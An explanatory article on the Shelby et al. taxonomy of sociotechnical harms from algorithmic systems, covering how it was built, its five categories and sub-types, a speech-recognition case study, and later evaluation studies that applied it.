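# The Shelby et al. (2023) taxonomy of sociotechnical harms from algorithmic systems

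## Why was the taxonomy made, and how?

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, by Renee Shelby and ten co-authors, appeared in August 2023 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Its taxonomy sorts the harms that algorithmic systems cause into five categories and 20 sub-types. An algorithmic system here means a product or service in which software ranks, classifies, predicts, recommends or generates, together with the setting in which people use it. Examples include search engines, voice assistants, chatbots and tools that screen job applicants.

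Shelby and colleagues built the taxonomy from other people's work. They collected 172 articles and reports that described harms, labelled the descriptions, and grouped the labels. They ran no experiments and did not derive their categories from a theory of harm. Most of the taxonomy's strengths and weaknesses follow from this method. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google, and the other three were at McGill University and the Australian National University.

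Shelby and colleagues use "sociotechnical" harm to mean an adverse experience that arises from the interplay of a technical system and the social relations around it. In one case they quote, a woman had left a controlling partner and then found him turning up wherever she went. One day the air conditioning in her car switched off while she was driving. She called customer support and discovered that a second person was connected to the car through its app. All of this could happen without the kind of defect an engineer might look for, such as poor training data or a threshold in the wrong place, because one owner can use the app's remote control for convenience and another can use it for stalking. Someone who tested the app without asking who might hold the second login would probably approve it.

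### The vocabulary already in use

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm, a distinction that most later writing on the subject has kept. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job interview or a loan, from certain people or groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays or classifies a group in ways that reinforce the group's lower standing, even if it doesn't deny anyone an opportunity or a resource.

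Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a much larger audience that December in a keynote at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. The word "bias" was awkward for that audience because, as Gizmodo explained in its report of the talk, it already had a mathematical meaning in machine learning, usually an error in estimation or a sample that over- or under-represents some population. Gizmodo also reported that researchers had said less about the unequal impact of their systems on people. Crawford described harms of allocation as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. An auditor can count refused loans by group, for example, but it is much less obvious what to count when an image search for a profession returns mostly men.

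The split soon became a standard reference. Harini Suresh and John Guttag used it to define harm in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019), but their own framework classifies causes by where problems enter during data collection, development, evaluation and deployment. Shelby and colleagues classify harms by what happens to people and largely leave causes aside. A team could therefore use both schemes, the first to find where a problem came from and the second to identify whom it hurts.

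A third term, "quality-of-service" harm, came from Sarah Bird and colleagues at Microsoft, who in 2020 described Fairlearn, a software toolkit for assessing the fairness of AI systems. It covers cases that the 2017 pair does not fit well. For example, a speech recogniser that makes more errors for some speakers is a worse product for them, even though it has not refused them anything or portrayed them. Jared Katzman and colleagues then found "representational harm" too coarse for image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs. They separated several kinds of it, such as erasing a social group. Shelby and colleagues adopted these finer terms for their sub-types and applied them to algorithmic systems in general.

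Hanna Wallach co-authored the 2017 paper, the Fairlearn report and the image-tagging study. So three of the five categories, and much of the detail inside one of them, come from a fairly small circle of researchers with close ties to Microsoft. This doesn't count against the terms, which many other people found useful, but agreement on them may be partly due to who proposed them first.

### Why another taxonomy?

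By 2022, several related classifications already existed. Michele Banko and colleagues had classified harmful online content, Ioannis Agrafiotis and colleagues the harms of cyber-attacks, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues the risks of language models. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had sorted cases by how an AI system fails to work.

Shelby and colleagues thought that each existing list of harms covered only part of the range. Some publications dealt with harms that follow from technical decisions, such as those about training data. Others dealt with harms people do to each other through a system, such as abuse. The few broader publications mostly started from one type of technology. The team thought practitioners still lacked a high-level overview. By practitioners they meant engineers who build models, product teams, social scientists who assess systems, and managers who set up ethics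 reviews.

The narrower lists don't serve such people well. A list built around one domain is little help to a team whose product falls outside it, and a company with products in many domains would need many lists, each with its own vocabulary. A list built around one model type goes out of date when the next type arrives. Shelby et al. mention code generation and text-to-image models as technologies for which a team might find little earlier research, and note that practitioners often have to think about harm before there are any users, or even a prototype. A list of system failures leaves out harms from technology that works as its makers intended, such as the car app in the stalking case.

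Narrower lists still have an advantage. Shelby and colleagues accept the view, common in the literature they reviewed, that people anticipate harms best when they have in mind a particular use, the communities it affects and the features of the technology. A general taxonomy supplies none of these details. They offer theirs as a supplement to existing assessments and a starting point for a shared vocabulary, and they decline to give guidance on how to identify, evaluate or control harms. A team can use the taxonomy as a set of prompts, but it still has to work out how they apply to its own product.

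### From 118 papers to 172 sources

Shelby et al. built the taxonomy from a scoping review, a literature review that maps what researchers have written on a topic without grading the quality of each study or pooling results. The taxonomy therefore includes a harm because somebody described it, which is not evidence of how often the harm occurs or how bad it is. Harms documented in careful field studies have the same standing as harms an author thought likely.

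Shelby and colleagues first searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing publications, using eight search terms. The search returned 118 papers, and they kept 85 after screening. They then added 125 sources found through citations, organisations that work on the subject and their own professional networks. They excluded 38 from the combined pool, leaving 172.

Since only 85 papers survived from the database search, at least 87 of the final 172, just over half, must have come from citations, organisations and personal contacts. Rerunning the eight searches would not recover them. The authors had decent reasons to look beyond the index. People often describe a harm without using likely search terms, and an index of computing publications is a poor place to look for advocacy groups' reports. But what they found this way depended on whom they read and knew, and most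 of the authors worked for the same company. It is hard to say whether this skewed the corpus, or in which direction.

According to the second of the paper's three versions, 46% of the corpus was conference papers, 32% was journal articles, and 22% was gray literature, which means reports and similar documents from outside academic publishing. Of all this literature, 68% dated from 2020 to 2022, so the taxonomy mostly reflects what researchers worried about in those three years. Hardly any of them could have been writing about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022.

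### From codes to categories

Two researchers independently charted the sources, which in a scoping review means extracting the relevant information from each source into a common form. They gave each kind of harm described in the sources a code, or short label. They continued until saturation, the point at which further reading produces no new codes.

The team then grouped the codes in three rounds of clustering, using reflexive thematic analysis. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed this method, treat the researchers' own standpoint as part of the interpretation. Unlike some other methods, theirs does not require two coders to show reliability by reaching the same answer. A second team could therefore read the same 172 sources just as carefully and arrive at four categories or seven. That seems acceptable for a map of a scattered literature, but it is more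 of a concern for anyone who wants to use the categories for measurement.

Where the literature had several terms for one idea, Shelby et al. chose the most cited, and they kept terms that were already established. They left "allocative" and "representational" unchanged, so a practitioner who meets either word in the taxonomy can search for it and find the earlier research. The rule also favours older terms over clearer new ones, since a term from 2022 would have had little time to gather citations.

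The initial codes were spread very unevenly across the categories. The table shows how many codes each category had and how many sub-types the authors eventually sorted them into.

| Category | Initial codes | Sub-types | Codes per sub-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Allocative | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Quality-of-service | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Interpersonal | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Social system | 68 | 5 | 13.6 |

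The three inherited categories hold 35 codes between them. The two that the authors formed themselves, for harms to people and their relationships and for large-scale effects on society, hold 134, or nearly four fifths of the total. Each code stands for a distinct description and counts once, however many papers contain that description, so the difference doesn't show that interpersonal and societal harms are more common or get more attention from researchers.

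The numbers probably reflect how far researchers had agreed on terms. After 2017, researchers writing about discriminatory hiring tools had a common phrase for the harm, so their papers yielded the same code. People who wrote about stalking, election interference or the water use of server farms came from different fields and had no common phrase, so their varied wording produced many codes.

Shelby et al.'s assessment of the literature partly fits this. They report more consensus and deeper work on representational and allocative harms than on others. But they also say researchers have likely under-described quality-of-service harms, the category with the fewest codes. A short list of codes can therefore mean either that researchers agree or that few have studied the category.

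The last column of the table shows that the authors had the most to decide in the two categories they added, interpersonal and societal harm. They grouped 134 codes into nine sub-types there, compared with 35 codes into 11 sub-types in the inherited categories, where other people had often already chosen the names. For example, they made privacy violations a sub-type of interpersonal harm, but another team could easily have given privacy its own category. The boundaries of the interpersonal and societal categories depend more on the judgement of these eleven people than the boundary of allocative harm does.

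Below the sub-types, the taxonomy lists specific harms. It has this many levels because authors in the corpus also described harms in different amounts of detail. Some wrote only "representational harms", others discussed erasure, and others described exactly how erasure showed up in one application. In the second version, Shelby and colleagues compare the taxonomy to an accordion that people can stretch or squeeze to suit their purpose. Someone drafting a general policy may need only the broad categories, while an engineer assembling a test dataset needs the specific harms.

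### Three versions of the paper

The authors posted three versions on the preprint server arXiv, the first in October 2022, and the differences matter to anyone citing the paper. The first version addresses the CHI community, the human–computer interaction researchers who meet at the CHI conference, and its discussion centers on three calls to action for practitioners.

The authors rewrote the discussion for the second version, and the accordion comes from that rewrite. The title of that version still causes some confusion. Google's publications page lists the conference paper, with its proceedings page numbers (723–741), as *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023). The abstract on that page mentions case studies that illustrate the taxonomy's usefulness, but the final version's abstract does not. Both titles refer to the same study, though a reader who sees both could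 easily assume there are two.

The biggest difference between the versions is in the method. Hilary Arksey and Lisa O'Malley's 2005 framework, the usual model for scoping reviews, has five stages and an optional sixth, in which the reviewers consult people with a stake in the topic. In the first two versions of the paper, Shelby and colleagues report carrying out this sixth stage with four groups of practitioners. The published version omits it. Shelby and colleagues made the taxonomy for practitioners, so consulting them would provide relevant evidence that it suits its purpose, but anyone who wants to rely on that evidence has to cite a draft.

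## What are the five kinds of harm?

Shelby and colleagues distinguish their five categories mainly by how a system comes to hurt people. Representational harm starts with beliefs about social groups that enter a system's data and outputs. Allocative harm occurs when a system's decisions keep a resource or an opportunity from people who are already disadvantaged. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some people because developers tuned it for the users they had in mind. Interpersonal harm comes from features that damage relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control over their life. Societal harm builds up in institutions, culture, the economy or the natural environment as algorithmic systems spread.

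The first three definitions depend on group identity. If a bank's software refused loans at random, it would hurt people, but it wouldn't cause allocative harm, because the definition requires that the harm fall on a historically marginalized group. The interpersonal and societal definitions don't require this, although Shelby et al. expect existing inequalities to affect who suffers most.

The list also runs roughly from effects on individuals to effects on whole societies, but only the last category has a fixed place on that scale. A demeaning search result, for example, can upset the person who sees it and also lower the standing of millions of people who never see it. Shelby and colleagues attach no importance to the order.

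Most of the examples in this table come from the list of specific harms in the second version of the paper.

| Category | Sub-type | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping | A system conveys oversimplified ideas of a group that support an unjust hierarchy | Women as submissive digital assistants |
| | Demeaning social groups | A system portrays a group as having lower status | Narratives that help to control or oppress a group |
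| | Erasing social groups | People, attributes or objects linked to a group are systematically absent | Unequal visibility; groups that a system cannot recognize |
| | Alienating social groups | Outputs fail to acknowledge someone's membership in a group | Descriptions of events that ignore injustice |
| | Denying self-identification | A system classifies people without their knowledge or consent | A binary gender label for a non-binary person |
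| | Reifying essentialist categories | A system treats social categories as facts of nature | Inferring gender from the shape of a face |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | People get unequal access to what they need to take part in society | Discrimination in housing, education or healthcare |
| | Economic loss | People lose money or income | Price discrimination; loss of advertising income |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation | People feel frustrated or excluded when technology fails because of their identity | Anger, disappointment, a sense of invisibility |
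| | Increased labor | People need extra effort to make a product work | Changing one's speech; time lost to failures |
| | Service or benefit loss | People get less from a product, or nothing | Degraded performance |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | The use or abuse of a system reduces autonomy | Profiling; compulsory use of a technology |
| | Technology-facilitated violence | Features help people to harass or attack others | Stalking, device lockout, online abuse |
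| | Diminished health and well-being | People suffer physical, emotional or reputational injury | Behavioral manipulation; misgendering |
| | Privacy violation | Personal information flows, or a system infers it, against someone's wishes | Identity theft; feelings of surveillance |
| Societal | Information harms | Shared knowledge deteriorates | Misinformation; true information spread to cause harm |
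| | Cultural harms | A culture loses stability, safety or values | Loss of cultural practices; weaker social bonds |
| | Political and civic harms | Government, rights or the legal system suffer | Election interference; wrongful arrest |
| | Macro socio-economic harms | Inequality and power imbalances in the economy grow | Labor exploitation; job displacement |
| | Environmental harms | The natural or built environment suffers | Depleted resources; injury to animals |

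### Representational harms

One of the paper's examples comes from Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising. Searches for first names associated with Black people brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names associated with white people. Shelby and colleagues count this as demeaning a social group because the advertisements link Black names with crime. An employer who looked up an applicant and acted on such an advertisement would also cause an allocative harm.

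Several of the sub-types are closely related. Stereotyping involves patterns of over- and under-representation, and erasure is the extreme case, in which a group hardly appears at all. For instance, a woman planning her wedding told researchers she was sick of searching for "lesbian wedding" and seeing straight weddings.

Software that guesses gender from photographs can cause both of the last two representational harms. It denies people the opportunity to self-identify, even when the label is correct, because they had no say in it. It also reifies an essentialist category, because its designers assumed that a face reveals a person's gender. Making the software more accurate would not solve either problem.

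### Allocative and quality-of-service harms

Shelby and colleagues limit allocative harm to areas that people's living standards depend on, including work, housing, schooling, medical care, credit and welfare services. When advertisers target housing ads by race, for example, people in the excluded groups see fewer homes to buy or rent and may never find out about the others.

The two allocative sub-types, opportunity loss and economic loss, often occur together. Economic loss is directly financial. For example, shoppers may see different prices for the same product, or a video platform's software may cut off a creator's advertising income because it misreads a word in a title. Hiring can reasonably go under either sub-type, since someone who misses out on a job loses both the opportunity and the pay. Shelby and colleagues discuss résumé-ranking software under opportunity loss, but their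 list of specific harms puts hiring discrimination under economic loss.

Quality-of-service harm normally affects users of the product. In one of the paper's examples, a voice technology user complained that a message had come out meaning the opposite of what was intended and had wasted a lot of someone else's time. The three sub-types are mostly different consequences of the same failure. The user is annoyed (alienation), has to repeat or correct the message (increased labor), and gets less out of the product than other people do (service or benefit loss). A team that finds one should probably look for the other two.

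### Interpersonal harms

An affordance is something a technology's design makes possible or easy. Interpersonal harms occur when affordances damage relations between people or communities. In the paper's most severe example, a loan app contacted a borrower's friends and relatives over WhatsApp to report an unpaid debt. The borrower lost friends, fell out with family, lost a job and attempted suicide. Shelby and colleagues classify this as diminished health and well-being, though it also involves privacy violation and financial loss.

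Some of the taxonomy's other examples of interpersonal harm don't involve a second person. A photo app showed someone a picture of their dead mother while they were at work, which distracted them for the rest of the day. Someone who had had a miscarriage kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes and had no way to tell the app to stop.

Shelby and colleagues give two reasons for including such cases. Algorithmic systems stand between people and institutions, so a harmful relation can exist without a harmful individual. Interpersonal harm can also have what they call an "intrapersonal" element, in which a person's sense of self or agency suffers. This reasoning is fair, but the name describes the category poorly. Someone recording distress caused by a recommendation system would not naturally look under "interpersonal", and it is odd to group privacy law and physical safety with cyberbullying.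 The category serves partly to hold harms to individuals that don't depend on group identity.

### Societal harms

Societal harms tend to be indirect and cumulative. Shelby and colleagues' example of political and civic harm is automated accounts that post political messages. One such account has little effect, but thousands can give the impression that most people hold an opinion, silence opponents and sway votes. Societal harms need not come from any one incident or fault, so they are hard to find by testing a product on its own.

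Some harms don't require anyone to use the product. Environmental harms include mining for materials, the energy developers use to train a model, the water server farms consume, and electronic waste. Macro socio-economic harms include poor conditions for workers who supply data and "flash crashes", which are sudden market falls that happen when automated trading fails at scale.

### Where the categories overlap

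The taxonomy lists "alienation" twice, with different meanings. As a representational harm, it concerns what a system's output leaves out about a group. If captioning software described a photograph of a civil rights march as "people walking down a street", the caption would be accurate, but people whose families had marched could still feel that it ignored them. As a quality-of-service harm, alienation is the frustration or anger people feel when a product fails because of who they are. If a survey only asked users whether they felt alienated, researchers could not tell which harm they had experienced.

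Financial harms are also hard to classify, because economic loss is allocative while job displacement is a macro socio-economic harm, which is a type of societal harm. The two are usually separated by scale and by who loses. If hiring software rejects a translator because of her ethnicity, the harm is allocative. If machine translation removes most of the work for translators of every background, the harm is societal. But the paper puts similar cases in both categories. Its example of economic loss is a language model that draws on artists' ideas and makes their work less profitable, and it also mentions image generators that undermine creative economies under macro socio-economic harm. The societal category seems better for both, because artists as such aren't a historically marginalized group.

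The distinction between representational and cultural harm also depends on scale. Shelby and colleagues classify an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly Black women as stereotyping, a type of representational harm. They classify a search for "thug" that returned mostly Black men as cultural harm, because a user described damage to the whole Black community. The two searches failed in much the same way, so an evaluator could record either one as both representational harm, for the images themselves, and cultural harm, for their accumulated effect.

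Doxxing (publishing someone's private details online) is listed as both online abuse and a privacy attack, and misgendering is listed under both erasure and emotional harm. Shelby and colleagues expect gray areas within and between categories, and they encourage people to consider several dimensions of a harm together. This overlap suits a team trying to think of everything that might go wrong, but adding up the harms in each category would count some of them more than once.

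### One example through all five categories

Shelby and colleagues discuss speech recognition at several points, mentioning unequal error rates, users who change how they speak, job application videos and court transcripts, but they don't connect these into one case. The representational and interpersonal steps in the following example are additions to their account.

The error rates come from a test of five commercial systems by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the results with human transcripts. Their measure was the word error rate:

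word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the human transcript. The average rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about 350 errors against 190 in a 1,000-word passage. (Because inserted words count as errors, a passage with 350 errors may have more than 650 correct words.) The difference was even larger among the worst transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that a transcript with a rate above 0.5 is unusable. By that standard, the software produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

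The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers used identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sound and recommended more diverse training recordings. This fits the quality-of-service mechanism well. However, the Black and white speakers came from two separate interview projects, so differences in the recordings could account for some of the gap.

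Current systems make far fewer errors on some kinds of speech than these historical figures show. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on recordings of people reading aloud from the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. The most accurate model for Black speakers had an error rate of 8.45% for them and 2.79% for white speakers, or about 85 and 28 errors per 1,000 words. Read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation, so the drop from 350 to 85 errors doesn't measure progress. Still, this model's error rate for Black speakers was about three times its rate for white speakers, compared with less than twice in the 2020 figures. With another model, Whisper-large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers was too small to be statistically clear.

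The errors create extra work for users. All three quality-of-service quotations in the taxonomy paper come from *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth et al., 2021), a two-week diary study of 30 African American users. Twenty-eight of them had changed how they spoke so that the technology would recognize their speech, and 23 felt frustrated by errors. The study only included people who already blamed errors on the way they spoke, so the proportions would probably be lower among African American users in general.

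In a larger study, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. When a system failed to recognize their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using the technology. More than half (53.5%) reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. This wasn't a random sample either, but the answers closely match increased labor, loss of service and alienation.

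*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and what companies disclose about them, classifies the 2020 finding under a single risk type, "unequal performance". The taxonomy's other categories cover what can happen after the software gets the words wrong.

The representational step concerns the standing of a dialect. African American English is a rule-governed variety of English. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on bias in speech technology, reports that the dialect remains stigmatized and that developers' design decisions treat standard American English as the norm. If a device works only after people drop their dialect, they may come to regard the dialect as a defect. A participant in Atlanta told Liang and Wassink, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Whether this counts as representational harm is debatable,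 because a faulty transcript doesn't portray anyone. The case for including it depends on the pattern of failures and on what speakers reasonably infer from that pattern.

Shelby and colleagues warn that poor transcription of job application videos can stigmatize people and cause allocative harm, but they don't describe how. If an employer's software transcribed recorded answers and ranked the transcripts, then at the 2020 rates a Black applicant's transcripts would contain nearly twice as many errors as a white applicant's, and a good answer could look incoherent. The technology publication Built In has reported that companies use AI services to screen applicants, but the error rates don't measure how often a bad transcript has kept someone from getting an interview.

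A benefits office could cause interpersonal harm by accepting calls only through an automated voice menu. A caller whose speech the menu can't recognize loses some control over their own affairs, and the taxonomy's list of specific harms includes being forced to use a technology to reach essential services. In a milder, real case from the study by Mengesha and colleagues, a participant's phone misrecognized a name and called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation.

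Transcription errors can also cause harm at the societal level when they occur in court records, and Shelby and colleagues list them among political and civic harms. Court reporters already use speech recognition to transcribe depositions and trials, according to Built In. One bad transcript harms one witness or defendant, but if transcripts were regularly less accurate for Black speakers across many courts, the legal system itself would be less fair, especially on appeal, where judges work largely from the written record. Shelby and colleagues cite the 2020 study for this harm, but that study measured errors in research interviews. A courtroom has different acoustics and often a human reporter who corrects the draft, so the size of the problem there could be quite different.

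## How is it used in evaluation and policy?

Researchers use the taxonomy in two main ways. Some take one of its definitions, such as the one for quality-of-service harm, and design a test for that harm. Others use its categories as a coding scheme for material such as metrics or survey answers. The taxonomy contains no metrics, thresholds or test procedures, so in both cases researchers have to supply their own.

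### Sorting 791 measures by harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) uses the taxonomy's five categories to sort 791 measures, meaning metrics or procedures for evaluating some property of an AI system. Shalaleh Rismani and Renee Shelby, who led the study, also co-wrote the taxonomy, and Google supported the study financially. The study therefore shows how the taxonomy's creators apply it, but provides little evidence of how easily other people could.

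The researchers started from eleven principles, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, that an earlier review had found in AI ethics guidelines. They searched two computing databases for peer-reviewed papers from January 2017 to August 2023 that proposed a way to measure whether a system follows one of these principles. After adding papers from citations and expert recommendations, they screened 1,618 papers and kept 257. Most of this work predates the widespread use of chatbots.

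Rismani and colleagues then analyzed each measure using ideas from safety engineering. The components of a system have attributes. For example, one attribute of a lending system's output is how loan approvals are distributed across groups. A measure quantifies an attribute, and a criterion is the threshold at which the value becomes worrying. Beyond that threshold, the system is in a hazardous state, which can lead to people experiencing harm.

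One of the measures, disparate impact, shows how this works:

disparate impact = approval rate for the disadvantaged group / approval rate for the advantaged group

Suppose a lender's software approves 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. The ratio is 0.6, below the minimum of 0.8 set by a common rule of thumb, so the software is in a hazardous state and could cause allocative harm. The ratio doesn't measure what happened to the people who were refused. Some may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher interest rate, and others may have lost a house.

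The table shows how many measures Rismani and colleagues assigned to each category. The fourth column, calculated from their percentages, counts measures of how people interact with a system's output, made for example by observing users or asking them questions.

| Category | Measures | Share | Measures involving users | Sub-types with no measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 104 | 13.1% | 0 | None reported |
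| Allocative | 198 | 25.0% | 14 | None reported |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 6.7% | 5 | None reported |
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29.2% | 114 | Technology-facilitated violence |
| Societal | 205 | 25.9% | 68 | Cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic |

Quality-of-service harm has the fewest measures, partly because of the coding rule. Many measures could fit several categories, and Rismani and colleagues categorized each one by how its original paper framed it. A gap in error rates between two groups would count as allocative in a paper about loans, but as quality-of-service in a paper about how well a product works. A team testing a product's quality of service could probably use many of the allocative measures.

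There are many measures for interpersonal and societal harm, but they are concentrated in a few areas. Of the 231 interpersonal measures, 107 are about privacy. None cover technology-facilitated violence, so a carmaker worried that its app could be used for stalking would find no measure to test for it.

Of the 205 societal measures, 139 are transparency measures, such as how well users understand a model's behavior. Rismani and colleagues count these as signals of information harm. This seems too broad, since a confusing explanation of one decision is very different from misinformation spreading through a society. Without the transparency measures, the societal category would have 66.

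A harm may be measurable even if its sub-type is empty. The search covered computing papers about ethical principles, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant measures aren't framed in terms of those principles. For instance, economists measure job losses, but their papers would rarely turn up in a computing database.

In the fourth column, only 19 of the 355 measures for representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms (about 5%) involve users, compared with 42% for the other two categories. The taxonomy defines these three categories by group identity, and all but four of their measures are fairness measures. Researchers mostly calculate these from a model or its outputs, which they can do without meeting anyone from the groups in question.

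Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A high score is a reason to expect harm, but it doesn't show who read the sentences or how they affected those readers. Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion, and even those papers seldom discussed which threshold was appropriate. Except in a few papers on energy use and emissions, researchers took measurements at a single point in time, although many harms build up gradually.

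They conclude that evaluators should assess whole systems, repeat their measurements over time, and distinguish measures of hazards from measures of harm. By that last distinction, most of the 791 measures measure hazards. The "104 representational measures" are better described as ways to detect conditions that might lead to representational harm.

### From a category to a measurement

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes four steps in designing a measurement: choosing a broad concept, defining it precisely and breaking it into measurable parts, writing procedures for labeling or scoring, and applying those procedures to data. The taxonomy is most useful in the first step. Its sub-types also help researchers start breaking a concept into parts, but the scoring procedures and data have to come from elsewhere.

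*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) defines quality-of-service harm much as the taxonomy does. The term goes back to the Fairlearn report, so its use isn't by itself a sign of the taxonomy's influence. The paper's audit of a shopping chatbot shows that evaluators still have much work to do after defining the harm.

Their method has five steps. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, submits them to the chatbot, and compares the quality of the answers. The auditor also has to decide what quality means for that product. Refusing to answer a direct question is bad service from a shopping assistant, but it may be good service from a tutoring chatbot if the student is meant to work out the answer.

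Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with example questions that Amazon had published. They used software to rewrite the questions from standard American English into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typos, for a total of 720 prompts. They marked an answer for "unsureness" if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed to lack information, and for "incorrectness" if the answer was wrong or didn't address the question.

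Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. It was also significantly more unsure with Indian and Singaporean English. Much of the trouble came from prompts that omitted "is" or "are", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus incorrectly answered 6 of 108 questions about a specific product when they included the verb, but failed on 25 of 36 that left it out, such as "this jacket machine washable?". In most of those failures, it searched for other products.

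This result is useful because Amazon could act on it by training Rufus to handle the missing verb. However, software wrote the dialect versions, and Harvey and colleagues caution that such an audit provides evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against its speakers. The software also left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect means little. The two faults capture only part of the taxonomy's category. They show that people would get less from the product, but not how much extra effort they would make or how they would feel about it.

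Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, did ask people how they felt. They held workshops and evaluations with a total of 59 participants from 19 countries to study how image generators portray cultures. They had planned to turn a list of cultural elements, such as clothing and food, into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Workshop participants with expertise in cultural studies warned against a universal test, so the researchers designed an evaluation in which people judge images of their own culture and discuss them with others who share it.

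Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators, from eight countries in all, judged 312 images from Google's Gemini. They rated how realistic each image was, whether it was stereotypical or demeaning, and how it made them feel. They found nearly three quarters of the images stereotypical and about half of those demeaning. Ugandan evaluators called 60% of their images demeaning, and several complained that even prompts naming the capital, Kampala, produced rural scenes and poverty. Swiss evaluators called all of their images stereotypical but none demeaning, because the pictures resembled the idealized Switzerland the country promotes to tourists.

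In the taxonomy, a stereotype is a representational harm only if it supports an unjust hierarchy, and the alpine clichés in the Swiss result hardly do that, because Switzerland is a rich country. The share of stereotypical images therefore overstates the share that would be harmful by the taxonomy's definition. To count representational harms, an evaluator would also need to ask whether the stereotype lowers the group's standing.

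Kiden and colleagues used the taxonomy mainly to interpret their findings, while their measured results came from the ratings. They classified the demeaning images and the blending of neighboring cultures as representational harm. Participants from minority cultures needed more attempts to get a recognizable image, if they could get one at all, which the team classified as quality-of-service harm. One participant had tried almost every AI platform without getting a recognizably Rohingya picture. The team classified the possible effect on tourism as societal harm, though Ugandan evaluators expected it to hurt their economy and Swiss evaluators expected it to help theirs. The taxonomy also gave the team a reason to consider effects beyond the pictures themselves.

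### The taxonomy as a questionnaire

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) carried out the most direct test of the categories as a coding scheme. They gave 251 students at two European universities multiple-choice questions with the categories as answer options, to find out which harms people associate with particular flaws in an AI system. The aim was to help developers anticipate those harms early.

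The taxonomy mostly doesn't cover the causes of harm, so Tantalaki and colleagues had to add five kinds of bias as causes, such as unrepresentative training data and the use of a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. They left out societal harms because these are too diffuse to attribute to a particular decision in a system's development. They used ChatGPT-4 to generate short scenarios about each bias in disease diagnosis and in hiring, then refined the wording. The scenarios took the viewpoints of a patient or job applicant, a developer, and a hospital or company. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, the students each read two scenarios and chose at most two harms per question. ChatGPT-4 also answered the questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

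Students mostly associated biased diagnosis with diminished health for patients, and biased hiring with lost opportunities for applicants. For instance, 80% chose diminished health when a diagnostic model was too simple to capture differences between patients, and 72% chose opportunity loss when a company had tested its hiring software on unrepresentative data. When asked about patients as a social group, 79% chose stereotyping when the system relied on a poor proxy for what it was supposed to measure.

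These answers are sensible, but they don't show that each bias has its own pattern of harms. Tantalaki and colleagues tested this separately for eight combinations of setting and affected party. The pattern differed between biases in only one combination, patients as a social group, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Four more met the looser threshold of 0.10 that they had chosen for exploratory work. About 16 people judged each scenario, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

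Some answers suggest that students had trouble with the categories. A few chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence, even after the lecture and a pilot study meant to remove ambiguities. Students often chose "diminished health and well-being" as the harm to a hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the hospital's reputation, which the taxonomy includes under that heading, but the students may have been thinking of the patients. A questionnaire for the public would probably work better with concrete descriptions than with the taxonomy's labels.

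### Do people agree on the categories?

None of these four papers gives a figure in its main text for agreement between people applying the taxonomy's categories. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 of the 791 measures, then met to reach a consensus. The lead author coded most of the rest, consulting the second researcher where necessary. Rismani and colleagues don't report how often the two disagreed. Because the categories overlap so much, another team could arrive at noticeably different totals.

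Tantalaki and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. For disease diagnosis, no single harm was chosen by at least half of the respondents in 4 of the 20 combinations of bias and affected party. Three of these four involved a system used in the wrong setting. Respondents might have disagreed because they expected different consequences or because they gave different names to the same consequence.

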